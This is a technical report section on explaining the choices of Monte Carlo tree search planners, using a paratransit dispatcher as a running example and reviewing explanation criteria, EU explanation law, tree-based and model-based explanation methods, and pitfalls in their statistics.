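In one of the printed examples, Khan and colleagues' program recommends two courses because they are likely to lead to six completed courses by the final term "about 0.86 times, which is as high as any other action." The program uses this wording when the recommended action has the highest frequency but less than twice the next highest. To the student, though, it sounds like a tie, which is no reason to prefer these courses. The student also cannot check the proof, because it depends on the rewards and on the value of the second-best action, and the student sees neither. The reasons are therefore sufficient only for somebody who has the whole model, and everybody else has to trust the program.

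Khan and colleagues also showed the explanations to 37 computer science students. Each student judged five recommendations, three with explanations from the program and two with explanations from human advisors. The program's explanations drew 111 responses:

- In 59% of them, the student could understand the explanation without any other information.
- In 71%, the student said it had provided extra information that helped with the decision.
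- In 69%, the student wanted more than the explanation contained.

Many of those who wanted more were unhappy with the model itself because it left out their interests, their career plans and the difficulty of the courses. An explanation can prove that an action is best in the model and still leave the user's question unanswered.

The students initially disagreed with the recommendation in 26 of the 111 cases, and the explanation changed their minds in 9 of these. The study didn't measure how good their decisions were, so it is unknown whether they were right to change their minds. When asked which explanation was most convincing, 57% chose both kinds together, 32% the advisor's alone and 11% the program's alone.

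Students also kept asking why the recommended courses were better than the ones they had in mind. Khan and colleagues therefore extended the program to show the same kinds of reasons for the student's preferred courses beside those for the recommended ones.

### When the values come from a sample

All of this assumes that the program has the exact values. Khan and colleagues computed the whole optimal policy beforehand, and could then produce an explanation in one to four seconds. People mostly use MCTS when computing the whole policy is infeasible, so the contributions, the frequencies and the value of the best alternative are estimates from a limited number of simulations.

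If each number in the example could be off by 0.5, the two reasons that added up to 9 might be worth only 5.5 + 2.5 = 8, while Green might be worth 8.5. Those two reasons would then no longer prove that the chosen action is better than Green. Adding the third reason at its lowest value brings the total to 8.5, which only ties Green. So when the values are estimates, even listing every reason may not be a sufficient explanation, although with exact values it always is unless two actions tie for best.

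Assuming the worst about every number at once is too pessimistic, since errors partly cancel out, and a program could do better by estimating the gap between Blue and Green directly. But there is a more basic problem with using estimates. Khan and colleagues point out that nobody can construct a sufficient explanation for an action that isn't optimal, because the best action would have a higher value. That protection is lost when the values are estimated. If a lucky run of simulations ranks Green first, the same procedure will produce a neat set of reasons why Green is best.

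The errors are also biased. A planner that recommends the action with the highest average tends to pick one whose simulations happened to go well, so its estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. The estimates for the alternatives are less certain, because the search runs few simulations on them (Red had 50 out of 1,000 in the earlier example). And "every alternative" can only mean those the planner searched, which in Chattanooga was at most ten.

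A weaker version of the standard could still require reasons that are sufficient according to the planner's estimates, at a stated level of confidence. If no set of reasons reached that level, the program could report this so that the dispatcher knows the search hasn't shown Blue to be better.

Baier and Kaisers considered requiring MCTS explanations to be "minimally sufficient", but decided not to commit to that or any other definition of an optimal explanation. This was mainly because what counts as sufficient depends on what the user already knows and can work out, and their program has no model of either. When a player asks why the program prefers one move to another, the question could stem from countless misunderstandings.

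### Soundness, completeness and satisfaction

Another pair of criteria, soundness and completeness, comes from research on how people learn to work with software (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*). An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it describes the system truthfully, and complete to the extent that it covers all of the system. The paper compares soundness to "nothing but the truth" in the courtroom oath and completeness to "the whole truth".

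Soundness is close to faithfulness. Completeness requires much more than sufficiency, because two reasons may be enough to establish that Blue beats Green while explaining almost nothing about how the planner works. "Complete" has other meanings, too. In one list in the seminar report by Baier and colleagues, it means that users feel the explanation has dealt with their questions and concerns, which a very short answer might do.

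In a small laboratory study, Kulesza and colleagues gave people a music recommender whose explanations varied in soundness and completeness. More complete explanations helped people better understand how the recommender worked, and people thought them more worth the effort of reading. When soundness was very low, people found the explanations more mentally demanding and lost trust in them. The researchers concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness. That may not be true for dispatching, because the people in the study had time to read and were trying to improve a playlist, whereas a dispatcher has to accept or reject one assignment while a passenger waits on the phone.

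*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) offers two questionnaires. The first is a "goodness" checklist that researchers or independent judges complete before the explanation reaches users. They answer yes or no to points such as whether the explanation has enough detail and whether it helps people know how to use the system. The second is a satisfaction scale for users who have worked with the system. They rate on a five-point scale how far they agree with similar statements, including that the explanation seems complete, is useful for their goals, and shows how accurate the system is.

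The satisfaction scale measures how well people feel they understand. A dispatcher might give top marks to a fluent but false account of Blue's advantages. Low scores are more informative, because an explanation that users find confusing or useless has probably failed, even if it is faithful. Hoffman and colleagues intended the scale to be used alongside tests of what users actually understand and how well they perform with the system.

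### Where the criteria collide

The most obvious conflict is between completeness and readability. A complete answer to "Why Blue?" would include every simulation, the selection rule, the default policy and the model of demand, which is more than a dispatcher could read while a passenger waits on the phone. Baier and Kaisers built two versions of their Connect Four explanations to explore this conflict. The shorter one mentions the alternative moves, and the longer one also shows the board after each of them and summarizes which winning lines become more or less likely. A dispatching program could start with one sentence and let the dispatcher ask for more.

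A sufficient explanation can also include irrelevant information. Suppose Green's 8 points consist of 4 from the clinic patients, 3 from later callers and 1 from short detours. Blue has 6, 3 and 1, so the two plans differ only in how they serve the clinic. A dispatcher who asks "Why not Green?" needs to hear only about the clinic. But the minimal sufficient explanation compares part of Blue's score with all of Green's. Blue's 6 points from the clinic are fewer than Green's 8, so the explanation adds the 3 from later callers to reach 9, even though the plans serve those callers equally well. This kind of explanation was designed to answer "Why Blue?", and it isn't always the shortest good answer to a question about one alternative.

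The strict standard is also most demanding where the decision matters least. If Green is worth 9.5 and Blue 10, the proof takes all three reasons, but a dispatcher who picked Green would lose only half a point. "Either would do, and Blue looks slightly better" would be shorter and more useful, although it proves nothing. (What to say about such close calls is a question for the later treatment of chance.)

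It is hard to make an explanation both faithful and intelligible because the planner's calculations aren't in the dispatcher's terms. The planner computes averages over hundreds of simulated afternoons. "Red would reach the clinic late" is a summary that a programmer designed the program to extract from those afternoons, and Red probably arrived on time in some of them. A faithful version would include how often Red was late.

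There may be no ranking of the criteria that suits everyone. Khan and colleagues think sufficiency mainly helps designers looking for faults in a model, while minimality helps users who want to understand a decision from as little information as possible. They are willing to relax either one to suit the audience. Baier and colleagues add that a system might explain its choices to challenge one user or to help a whole team cooperate, and these purposes call for different explanations.

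An explanation for a dispatcher who has to accept or overrule a plan should probably give up completeness first and faithfulness last. The dispatcher mainly contributes knowledge that the planner lacks, such as the closed bridge. They can check a faithful reason against that knowledge even if it is incomplete, but with an unfaithful reason they would be checking something that played no part in the decision.

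### What European law requires

Courts have also had to decide what counts as an adequate explanation. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer a poor risk. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people in that position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the customer wanted to know what that meant.

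The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

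The Court asked for what this report calls faithfulness, brevity and intelligibility, and it accepted the answer to a what-if question as one way to provide them. It didn't ask for proof that the decision was the best one. An operator who sent a passenger the whole search tree would presumably not meet these requirements.

This right belongs to the person whom the decision affects, so it would help the passenger rather than the dispatcher. It covers decisions that use personal data, that a machine makes alone, and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Refusing someone a ride to dialysis might be serious enough. The right does not apply if a dispatcher really makes the decision, but it may still apply if the dispatcher approves everything the planner proposes. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision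 if the lender relies heavily on it.

The EU's AI Act has rules for both the dispatcher and the affected person. Article 14 requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, override it, and stay alert to automation bias, the habit of relying too much on a machine. This is the closest the law comes to meeting the dispatcher's needs, but it gives the dispatcher no personal right to an explanation of each recommendation. Article 86 lets the affected person ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, it also applies when a human decides on the basis of the system's output.

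Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a week before that date. The amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, moves Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, includes employment, education, migration and access to essential services among its examples of Annex III fields.

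Article 86 isn't on the list of postponed provisions, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. It probably has little effect yet, because it depends on the category of high-risk systems, and the rules that define this category don't apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use by the relevant date until somebody significantly changes their design, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A court could read the text differently.

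What the Act means for a planner depends on its job:

| Planner | Likely status | Who benefits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dispatches ambulances or sets their priority | High-risk under Annex III | The dispatcher under Article 14, the patient under Article 86 |
| Recommends treatment, and is a medical device that needs outside certification | High-risk as a regulated product | The clinician under Article 14; Article 86 doesn't apply |
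| Assigns paratransit passengers to vehicles | Probably not high-risk | Nobody under these two articles; the passenger may have the GDPR right |

The paratransit planner is the least certain case. It could count as high-risk if a public authority used it to decide who is entitled to an essential service, but choosing between Blue and Red does not decide entitlement. Annex III also covers safety components in the management of road traffic. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes tools used only for purposes such as service efficiency from that category, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The dispatcher in Chattanooga is outside the EU and has no rights under either law.

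A search-based planner may not count as an AI system. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines excluded some simple programs, such as a traditional chess program. However, the 2026 amendment lists "AI systems based on search and optimisation" among the categories of technology that official inspectors may assess. A planner that learns its model of demand from past requests, as the one in Chattanooga does, seems more likely to count than one that relies entirely on hand-written rules.

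Developers who want to comply with the Act have little guidance so far. The Act presumes that a system meets its requirements if it follows official European standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on how companies manage quality, had appeared by then. The rest were still under development.

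## How can a search tree answer "why this?" and "why not that?"

To explain a choice, a program first has to extract the reasons from the search tree. In the invented example, the tree records 1,000 simulated afternoons, 700 with the passenger on Blue, 250 on Green and 50 on Red. Most of that record is irrelevant to any one question. Baier and Kaisers divide the extraction into two operations. In "tree simplification", the program cuts the tree down to the few states and actions that matter for the question, and in "subtree summarization", it describes what the search found below each of them.

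For "Why not Red?", the smallest useful cut of the tree contains the present state, the actions Blue and Red, and the state that follows each. The summary compares the 700 simulations below Blue with the 50 below Red. Suppose a clinic patient waited more than half an hour in 84 of the 700 and in 20 of the 50. The answer could be: "With Red, a clinic patient waited over half an hour in 40% of the simulated afternoons, compared with 12% for Blue." Both percentages depend on later branches that the dispatcher does not see.

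### Two commands for two board games

Baier and Kaisers built these operations into a program for Connect Four, where players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, and Breakthrough, where each player tries to get a piece to the far side of the board.

A player who types "explain decision" first sees the moves the program rates most likely over the next few turns, known as the principal variation, with the main alternatives at each step. The program puts the statistics into words, so it might describe one reply as possibly equal to the best and another as "definitely worse", depending on how far the confidence intervals of their values overlap.

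The program then describes the whole position. In Connect Four, it lists the lines of four that each side is most likely to complete, and colours each square by how strongly owning it correlates with winning. In Breakthrough, it shows how strongly each piece's survival correlates with winning. Owning a square may correlate with winning only because players who are already ahead tend to get it, but a beginner could easily take the colours as advice on where to play.

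Finally, the program compares the recommended move with all the other moves pooled together. For Breakthrough, it shows how the move changes each piece's chances of being captured or of winning the game. Pooling has a drawback when one alternative has most of the simulations. In the dispatcher's case, Green has 250 of the 300 simulations for the alternatives to Blue, so a dispatcher who was thinking of Red would mostly learn about Green.

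The "why not" command avoids this because the player names the alternative. The program shows the principal variation after its own move and after the player's, then compares the two moves on the same facts as before. It can go into more detail because it covers only two branches. A third command, "explore", lets the player go to any state in the tree and ask both questions there.

The principal variation would be less help to a dispatcher. In a board game, the next event is an opponent's move, which a good player can often predict, but in dispatching it is a phone call, which is harder to predict. If even the most likely caller has only a 5% chance of being next, any particular sequence of three callers has at most a 1 in 8,000 chance, so the principal variation would show the dispatcher events that almost certainly won't happen. Explanations for dispatchers therefore have to rely more on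 summaries of many possible futures. Baier and Kaisers didn't test their explanations on users, so it is also unclear how well they work for board games.

### Which branches to cut

In Baier and Kaisers's program, fixed settings determine how many moves and alternatives the player sees. Bustin and Goldman (2024), in *Structure and Reduction of MCTS for Explainable-AI*, propose a general rule for cutting the tree. Their example is a self-driving car with seven possible actions, such as braking gently, moving left or simply carrying on. They treat the shares of visits at each node as probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and calculate the entropy, a measure of how evenly the visits are spread:

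H = −(p₁ · log₂ p₁ + p₂ · log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is zero if every visit went to one action and highest if all actions got the same number of visits. For the three vehicles, with 70%, 25% and 5% of the visits, it is 1.08 bits out of a maximum of 1.58. The entropy of a subtree is its top node's own entropy plus the average entropy of the subtrees below that node, weighted by visits. The program can update it during the search, in the same step that passes scores back up the tree.

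To shrink the tree, the program removes whole branches and tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

H(tree) − β · log₂|A| · (number of nodes)

Here |A| is the number of possible actions, and β sets the penalty for keeping a node. The formula favours a small tree that still shows where the search considered several options. Because the best set of cuts is hard to find, Bustin and Goldman use approximate methods that make one promising cut at a time.

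In one of Bustin and Goldman's examples, the method reduces a tree with 100 visits to one with 35. In the original tree, carrying on had 70 visits and an average score of 16.99, while gentle braking had only 7 visits but a slightly higher average of 17.37. In the reduced tree, gentle braking is a single state with nothing below it. A passenger might ask why the car didn't brake when braking scored higher, and the reduced tree no longer contains the information needed to answer. The rule cuts the tree without taking the question into account, so an explainer would need to keep the full tree as well.

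Bustin and Goldman also suggest describing entropy in sentences. If entropy is lower below the chosen action than below the others, the program could report that the algorithm is more confident about its later choices. If it is higher, the program could report that the action "opens many possibilities for future actions." Both sentences could mislead. Raising the constant c in the selection rule from 0.5 to 2 would raise the entropy from 1.08 to 1.51 bits even if nothing on the road changed. High entropy can also mean that the options are equally bad, or that the search was too short to tell them apart.

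Their idea of comparing successive trees seems more useful. If the current tree differs greatly from the previous search's branch for the same moment, something unexpected has probably happened. The difference could help explain why the passenger has moved from Blue to Green, as long as the program can rule out ordinary variation between searches.

### Which facts to report

Once the program has chosen the branches, it can describe them by search statistics or by features of the situation. Sironi, Wilbik and Winands (2023) compared the two in SameGame, a puzzle in which the player clears a board by removing groups of blocks of the same colour. They generated explanations of MCTS recommendations from templates, using statistics, board features or both. Some explanations looked only at the move in question, some compared it with the alternatives, and some followed the expected sequence of moves.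 The 22 participants rated each kind for usefulness from 1 to 5, with these average results:

| What the explanation covers | Search statistics | Board features | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The move alone | 2.05 | 3.59 | 2.95 |
| The move and its alternatives | 2.77 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| The expected sequence | 2.59 | 3.91 | 3.55 |

For the lowest-rated kind of explanation, people were told, for example, that a move had the highest maximum score, 1,481, and that the algorithm had evaluated it 3,307,849 times. The board features included the size of the colour groups after the move. Unfamiliarity with AI can't explain the preference for board features, since 18 of the 22 participants rated themselves as knowledgeable about AI, while 17 were novices at the game. But each kind of explanation came with a different board, so the boards may account for some of the differences in ratings.

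The researchers also wrote one deceptive explanation by hand, which justified the recommended move with bad features and the rejected move with good ones. Participants rated its usefulness at 3.45, higher than any of the explanations based on statistics alone. The researchers suspect that its length made it look thorough and kept people from checking whether the reasons made sense. A dispatcher in a hurry might also fail to check, so the program has to get the facts right before it shows anyone an explanation.

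### From a question to a formula

An and colleagues designed an explainer that checks facts about the dispatcher's situation against the tree. It handles "Will the passenger be late?" in four steps:

1. The dispatcher picks a ready-made question and fills in the gaps: which passenger, pick-up or drop-off, early or late.
2. The program selects the matching logical formula and fills in the passenger's details.
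3. It checks the formula at each state in the tree, and records how many minutes late the passenger is wherever the formula fails.
4. It puts the results into a text template and shows the dispatcher the finished answer.

The formulas are in computation tree logic (CTL), a logic for statements about branching futures that engineers use to check hardware and software designs. Its operators come in pairs of letters. The first letter is A for "on all branches" or E for "on at least one branch". The second is G for "always", F for "eventually" or X for "in the next state". The formula for a late drop-off is

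AG(t_est ≤ t_d + t_a)

where t_est is the estimated drop-off time, t_d the requested time and t_a the allowed margin. It means that on every branch, and in every state along it, the passenger is due to arrive within the margin. If the passenger asked for 5:33 and the margin is 15 minutes, the estimate must never go past 5:48. The estimate can change from state to state, because each new caller may add a stop to the route.

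The dispatcher asked whether the passenger would be late, and the formula means that the passenger never will be, so the answer is yes if the formula is false. The opposite of "always on time" is EF(late), which means that the passenger is late at some point on at least one branch. In their introduction, An and colleagues instead translate the question as AG(t_est > t_allowed), which means that the passenger is late on every branch. If the passenger is late on some branches and on time on others, both the "always on time" formula and the AG translation are false. A program that used the AG translation would answer "no" to a dispatcher who ought to be warned.

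To answer "Why not Red?", the program first checks the branch below Red against hard rules, such as the number of seats. If it finds no violation, it checks the pick-up and drop-off times, and it can compare Red's score with Blue's. This keeps "Red isn't allowed" separate from "Red is worse". But one broken rule below Red doesn't show that Red is impossible, because the planner might avoid breaking it by making a different choice later.

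With this method, the same question about the same tree always gets the same answer, and a programmer can trace each number back to particular states. But someone has to write the questions, formulas and answers in advance. Lu and colleagues object that experts must redesign such templates for every new task, and they use a language model instead. A later section covers the problems with that approach.

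### "In all futures" means all sampled futures

When engineers check a design with CTL, the program normally covers every state the system can reach, so a formula that passes is proven. A search tree contains only the futures that the search sampled, about 150 in An and colleagues' sample answer.

Suppose the passenger has a 1% chance of being late. If the simulations are independent, 150 of them will contain no late arrival about 22% of the time, and the program will then answer that the passenger is on time "in all futures". With 1,000 simulations, at least one late arrival is almost certain, so the answer will almost certainly be different even though the chance of being late is still 1%. "On time in all 150 simulated futures" would be accurate.

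A failed formula is firmer evidence, since one late arrival is enough to show that lateness is possible in the planner's model. But almost any plan can go wrong somehow, so the dispatcher learns very little from this. An and colleagues list a formula that requires the passenger to eventually be dropped off on every branch. Formulas like this can also fail just because the search stopped before the vehicle arrived.

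Some versions of MCTS do produce proofs. Kowalski and colleagues propose using well-known enhancements of the algorithm as extra evidence for explanations. One of them, score-bounded MCTS, keeps track of the best and worst results still possible from each state. When the two are equal, the result is certain. In a Connect Four position, their program could report that its move led to a proven win in two turns. One alternative had an average score of 0.2 over only five simulations, slightly better than even on a scale from −1 to 1, although the search had already proven that it loses. An explanation based on that average would have been badly misleading.

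Proofs like this are feasible because Connect Four has no chance events and at most seven possible moves per turn. A dispatcher's planner would have to cover every possible caller, so it could probably prove only simple facts, such as Red having no free seat.

Other enhancements provide context. One records each move's average score over all simulations, whatever the position. Another does the same for short sequences of moves, which shows how well a move works as a reply. In one Breakthrough game, the program chose a move with an estimated 87% chance of winning. Three other moves had better overall averages, but the chosen one was the best reply to the opponent's last move. A planner could tell a dispatcher, "Red is usually the better vehicle for this part of town, but not right after a call from the clinic." That could help experienced dispatchers, because a choice that surprises them often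 breaks a rule of thumb that is usually right.

The Breakthrough example also shows how a template can misstate a correct number. The text describes the chosen move as better than the rest by "at least 85.99%", but 85.99% is the move's own win rate as a reply. The statistics printed beside the text include one rival move with a win rate of 73.8%, which the chosen move beats by about 12 percentage points. Kowalski and colleagues present their program as a proof of concept and haven't tested it with users.

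### What the percentages count

In An and colleagues' sample answer, the passenger may be 19 to 27 minutes late, and the vehicle misses the desired time in about 10% of cases. As described in the paper, this 10% is a share of the states in the search tree. The program calculates it from violations "across all expanded nodes", and the published procedure goes through the nodes one by one, with no mention of weighting by visits or probability. A dispatcher would instead take it as a 10% chance of being late.

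A small example shows the difference. Suppose the passenger is on Blue, the search looks only one call ahead, and it finds three possible outcomes:

| Next caller | Vehicle for that caller | Simulations | Blue's passenger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital | Green | 80 | On time |
| Suburb | Green | 15 | On time |
| Suburb | Blue | 5 | Late |

The same tree can give three figures for how often the passenger is late, depending on what the program counts. The passenger is late in one of the three states, or 33%, but in only 5 of the 100 simulations, or 5%. If the planner would send Green to the suburban caller, as the visits suggest, the passenger won't be late, so the figure is 0%.

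Counting states can also make a plan look too safe. Suppose there is a single future with five states, and a late call delays the passenger just before the last one. The passenger is certain to be late, even though only 20% of the states show a delay.

Weighting each state by its visits would only partly help. The visit counts roughly follow the probabilities in the planner's model where branches divide by chance, but where they divide by the planner's own choices, the counts also include its trials of weak options. The dispatcher needs to know how likely the passenger is to be late if the planner chooses well later. To estimate that, the program would follow the best action at every choice and weight each possible caller by the modelled probability, but it would soon run short of simulations deep in the tree.

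This matters most for "why not" questions. After 700 simulations of Blue, the search has had time to find good follow-ups, but after only 50 of Red, many of the states below Red come from first attempts at later choices. Red will therefore tend to look worse than it is, whether the program counts states or simulations. The remedy is to search the less-searched branch further, an option that An and colleagues also offer and a later section explains.

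The sample answer also attributes the delay to about four other stops that the vehicle will make first. The number of stops comes from the tree, but the words "the primary reason for this delay" are part of the template. An and colleagues do not describe any check that the stops cause the delay, which could equally come from one long detour.

### A score of 192 against 35

In their sample answer to a "why not" question, the recommended vehicle has a composite score of 192, compared with 35 for the alternative, and improves the service rate by more than 400% and punctuality by more than 450%. None of these figures means much to a dispatcher, even though they sound like overwhelming reasons.

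The scores have no unit and no natural zero. If the designer added 1,000 points to every outcome, the scores would be 1,192 and 1,035. The planner would still rank the vehicles in the same order, but the recommended vehicle would score 15% higher instead of 449% higher. The punctuality figure has a similar problem. An and colleagues' reward formula measures punctuality as a difference in time, which can be zero or negative, so a percentage improvement in it may make no sense.

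The claim about the service rate is easier to check because the rate has a natural zero. An improvement of more than 400% means that the rate is over five times as high. Since no plan can serve more than 100% of requests, the alternative would have to serve fewer than 20%. In Wilbur and colleagues' tests with three vehicles, even the method that ignored future callers served a median of 81.7%. Changing one passenger's assignment is very unlikely to lower the rate that much.

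An and colleagues don't define the composite score, so the cause is uncertain, but the program may have compared total scores instead of averages. In the invented example, Blue averages 0.62 over 700 tries and Red averages 0.49 over 50, so their totals are 434 and 24.5. Blue's total is almost 18 times as high, mainly because the search tried Blue more often.

The answer names the right kinds of reason, because the planner's reward includes both requests served and punctuality. But it would be more useful if it were expressed in passengers and minutes, as in "With Red, we would probably have to refuse one more caller this afternoon."

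### The reasons people give

Designers could also base a program's explanations on how people explain plans to each other. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people four planning problems, each with its best plan. They then added a restriction that made the plan longer or the problem impossible, and asked participants to explain why. Each participant answered two questions per problem, which produced 160 explanations.

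In one problem, a driver has to deliver cereals to a grocer and meat to a butcher. With a refrigerated truck, the quickest route goes to the grocer first and takes 25 minutes of driving. With an unrefrigerated truck, the meat would spoil on the way, so the driver has to visit the butcher first and the driving takes 35 minutes. Participants had to explain the difference.

The researchers looked for "abstractions", details of the problem that one could remove to make it easier. Let D be the difference in cost between the original plan and the restricted one, and D_α the difference after removing detail α from both problems. The degree of convergence is

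1 − D_α / D

A value of 1 means that removing the detail closes the gap completely. If meat never spoiled, both trucks could take the 25-minute route, so the spoilage rule accounts for the whole difference. A second measure, the degree of perturbation, is the proportional change in the original plan's cost. Here it is zero, because the refrigerated truck's route stays the same.

Of the 160 explanations, 151 mentioned at least one such detail, partly because the definition covers almost any rule, duration or property of an object. About half of those 151 relied on a single detail. More informatively, 123 of the 160 gave a cause, while the other 37 only described how the plans differed.

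People also sometimes blamed the wrong things. Participants mentioned removable details 265 times. Removing the detail closed the gap completely in 159 cases, partly in 58 and not at all in 48. For instance, several participants thought a satellite's plan took longer because a second instrument had to be switched on and calibrated, but this could happen while the satellite was doing something else. A program that imitates human explanations should therefore test each reason before giving it.

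Unlike dispatchers, the participants in this study faced problems that involved no chance, and they had a full written description of each one. Still, the results suggest a limit of the methods based on search trees. "A clinic patient waited over half an hour in 40% of Red's simulations" describes a difference between two plans but doesn't give its cause, which might be that the clinic closes early today. The original tree can't show whether this is the cause, because the clinic closes early in every one of its simulated afternoons. To test it, a program would need to run new searches with a different closing time, using the faithfulness check described earlier.

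## How can a choice be explained by its goals, trade-offs and causes?

The clinic's closing time is part of the planner's model of the task, along with the rewards, the travel times and the likely callers. A program can look for reasons in that model without consulting the search tree. It can simulate the user's alternative, identify the trade-offs the planner made, or change one item in the model and see whether the best action changes. Researchers developed most of these methods for planners that have a complete policy before anyone asks a question. MCTS has no such policy, which makes the methods harder to apply.

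### Comparing the consequences of two policies

*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method for explaining programs that learn a policy by trial and error. The method is based on the belief that people who don't know how a program learned its behaviour mostly want to know what will happen and whether the program counts it as good or bad. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid to the opposite corner while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. The user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up.

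The method first turns the user's alternative into a policy of its own:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t(s, a) is the value that the agent has learned for action a in state s. Q_I(s, a) is a bonus for the actions the user named, just large enough to make them look better than the agent's own choice. The bonus fades with distance from the present state, so the agent follows the user's route for a while and then returns to its usual behaviour. (The formula that van der Waa and colleagues print for the bonus seems to have a sign reversed, since it would penalize any action that earns less than the agent's own.)

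The program then simulates both policies and uses classifiers to translate the results into the user's terms. The classifiers recognise situations such as "next to a trap" and outcomes such as "in the forest", which the developer has marked as good or bad. The explanation lists what happens under one policy but not the other.

Treating the foil as a policy separates two questions that a dispatcher could easily confuse. "Why not Red?" is about changing one assignment and leaving the planner free to choose well afterwards, whereas "Why don't you just send the nearest vehicle?" is about a rule that applies to every assignment that afternoon. Sending the nearest vehicle once may do little harm, but doing it all afternoon could mean refusing several callers.

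Comparing lists works less well for dispatching. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a clinic patient waits too long on 12% of afternoons with Blue and 40% with Red. A long wait can happen under both policies, so a program that lists only the differences would omit it. The method can also follow only the most probable path, taking the most likely next state at each step, and a long wait might then appear on neither list. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that a program could instead model the whole distribution of possible paths. A dispatcher's program would have to do something similar and report how often each consequence occurs.

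### What the planner gave up

A list of consequences doesn't say why the planner prefers one set to another. If Red means less driving and Blue means fewer late passengers, the dispatcher also needs to know how the planner weighs driving against lateness. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, explain plans by this kind of trade-off. Their planner minimizes a weighted sum of costs:

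C(s, a) = k₁ · QA₁(s, a) + k₂ · QA₂(s, a) + …

Each QA (quality attribute) is something the user cares about, such as travel time. The weights k₁, k₂ and so on are positive numbers that represent how much each attribute matters.

Their example is a robot that drives through a building and tries to be quick, avoid collisions and keep out of private areas. The program reports each attribute in a form that suits it. It gives travel time in units, such as "10 minutes", and collisions as an expected number, such as 0.8. Intrusiveness has only a made-up scale, so a total would be meaningless, and the program instead reports that the robot will be non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two. This avoids the problem with composite scores such as 192 against 35.

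To find alternatives, the program solves the task again for each attribute, requiring that attribute to improve by a certain amount. Among the plans that qualify, it looks for one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan does better on one attribute without doing worse on another. If the required improvement is tiny, the alternative may be almost identical to the original plan, and the user learns nothing from it. The explanation follows a template. For instance, it might state that the robot could arrive five minutes sooner by another route, but that the time saved isn't worth the 0.4 additional collisions expected.

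Here is how this might look for the dispatcher. Suppose the planner minimizes extra driving and lateness, and counts a minute of lateness as heavily as three minutes of driving. These are the expected totals for the rest of the afternoon:

| Vehicle | Extra driving | Lateness, all passengers | Weighted cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue | 24 min | 4 min | 24 + 3 × 4 = 36 |
| Green | 26 min | 5 min | 26 + 3 × 5 = 41 |
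| Red | 12 min | 10 min | 12 + 3 × 10 = 42 |

No other option makes passengers less late than Blue does. When the program looks for an option with less driving, it finds Red and can report, "Red would save 12 minutes of driving, but passengers would be 6 minutes later in total." It doesn't mention Green, even though Green ranks above Red overall, because Blue is better than Green on both lateness and driving, so there is no trade-off to explain.

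Whether 12 minutes of driving is worth 6 minutes of lateness depends on the weight. If w is the weight on lateness, Blue's total is 24 + 4w and Red's is 12 + 10w. The lower total wins, and they are equal when w is 2. So the program could add that Red would win if a minute of lateness counted for less than two minutes of driving. This is more useful than "not worth it", because a dispatcher who disagrees can dispute a specific number. Changing the weight won't resolve some objections, though, because a weighted sum treats one passenger who is ten minutes late the same as ten passengers who are each one minute late, whatever value w has.

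The method suits An and colleagues' planner, whose reward is already a weighted sum, but it would reveal no trade-off in the Chattanooga planner, which rewards only served requests. It also requires solving the whole MDP again for every attribute, with variables for each combination of state and action, which is infeasible for a task large enough to need MCTS. A search could keep separate averages for driving and lateness on each branch, but it would then compare only estimates for the vehicles it had tried.

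### Tracing causes through the calculation

The planner's choice depends not only on its weights but also on the clinic's hours, the passengers already on board and the chance of a call at four. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) brings all of these influences into one framework by treating the planner's calculation as a system of causes and effects.

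They use a structural causal model, which has three parts: background conditions that stay fixed, variables that might be causes, and equations that say how the variables affect one another. For an MDP, the equations are the ones that solve it:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

V(s) is the value of state s, the highest expected reward from there onwards. The sum runs over every state s′ that could come next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The planner picks the action with the largest sum. If a reward late in the afternoon changes, so do the values of the states that lead to it, then those of the states before them, back to the present. This may change which vehicle the planner chooses.

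Because the model describes only how the planner decides, it can help to explain why the planner sent Blue, but not why Blue then got stuck and arrived late. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) applies the same kind of model to chance events.

Changing one fact at a time to see whether the planner's choice changes can miss the causes of that choice when there is more than one good reason for it. Suppose Red would be late for the clinic, which closes early today, and Red's driver also finishes too soon to fit in the extra trip. Either fact is enough to make Blue the best choice. If only the clinic's closing time or only the driver's shift changed, the planner would still pick Blue because of the other, so the test would wrongly suggest that neither fact matters.

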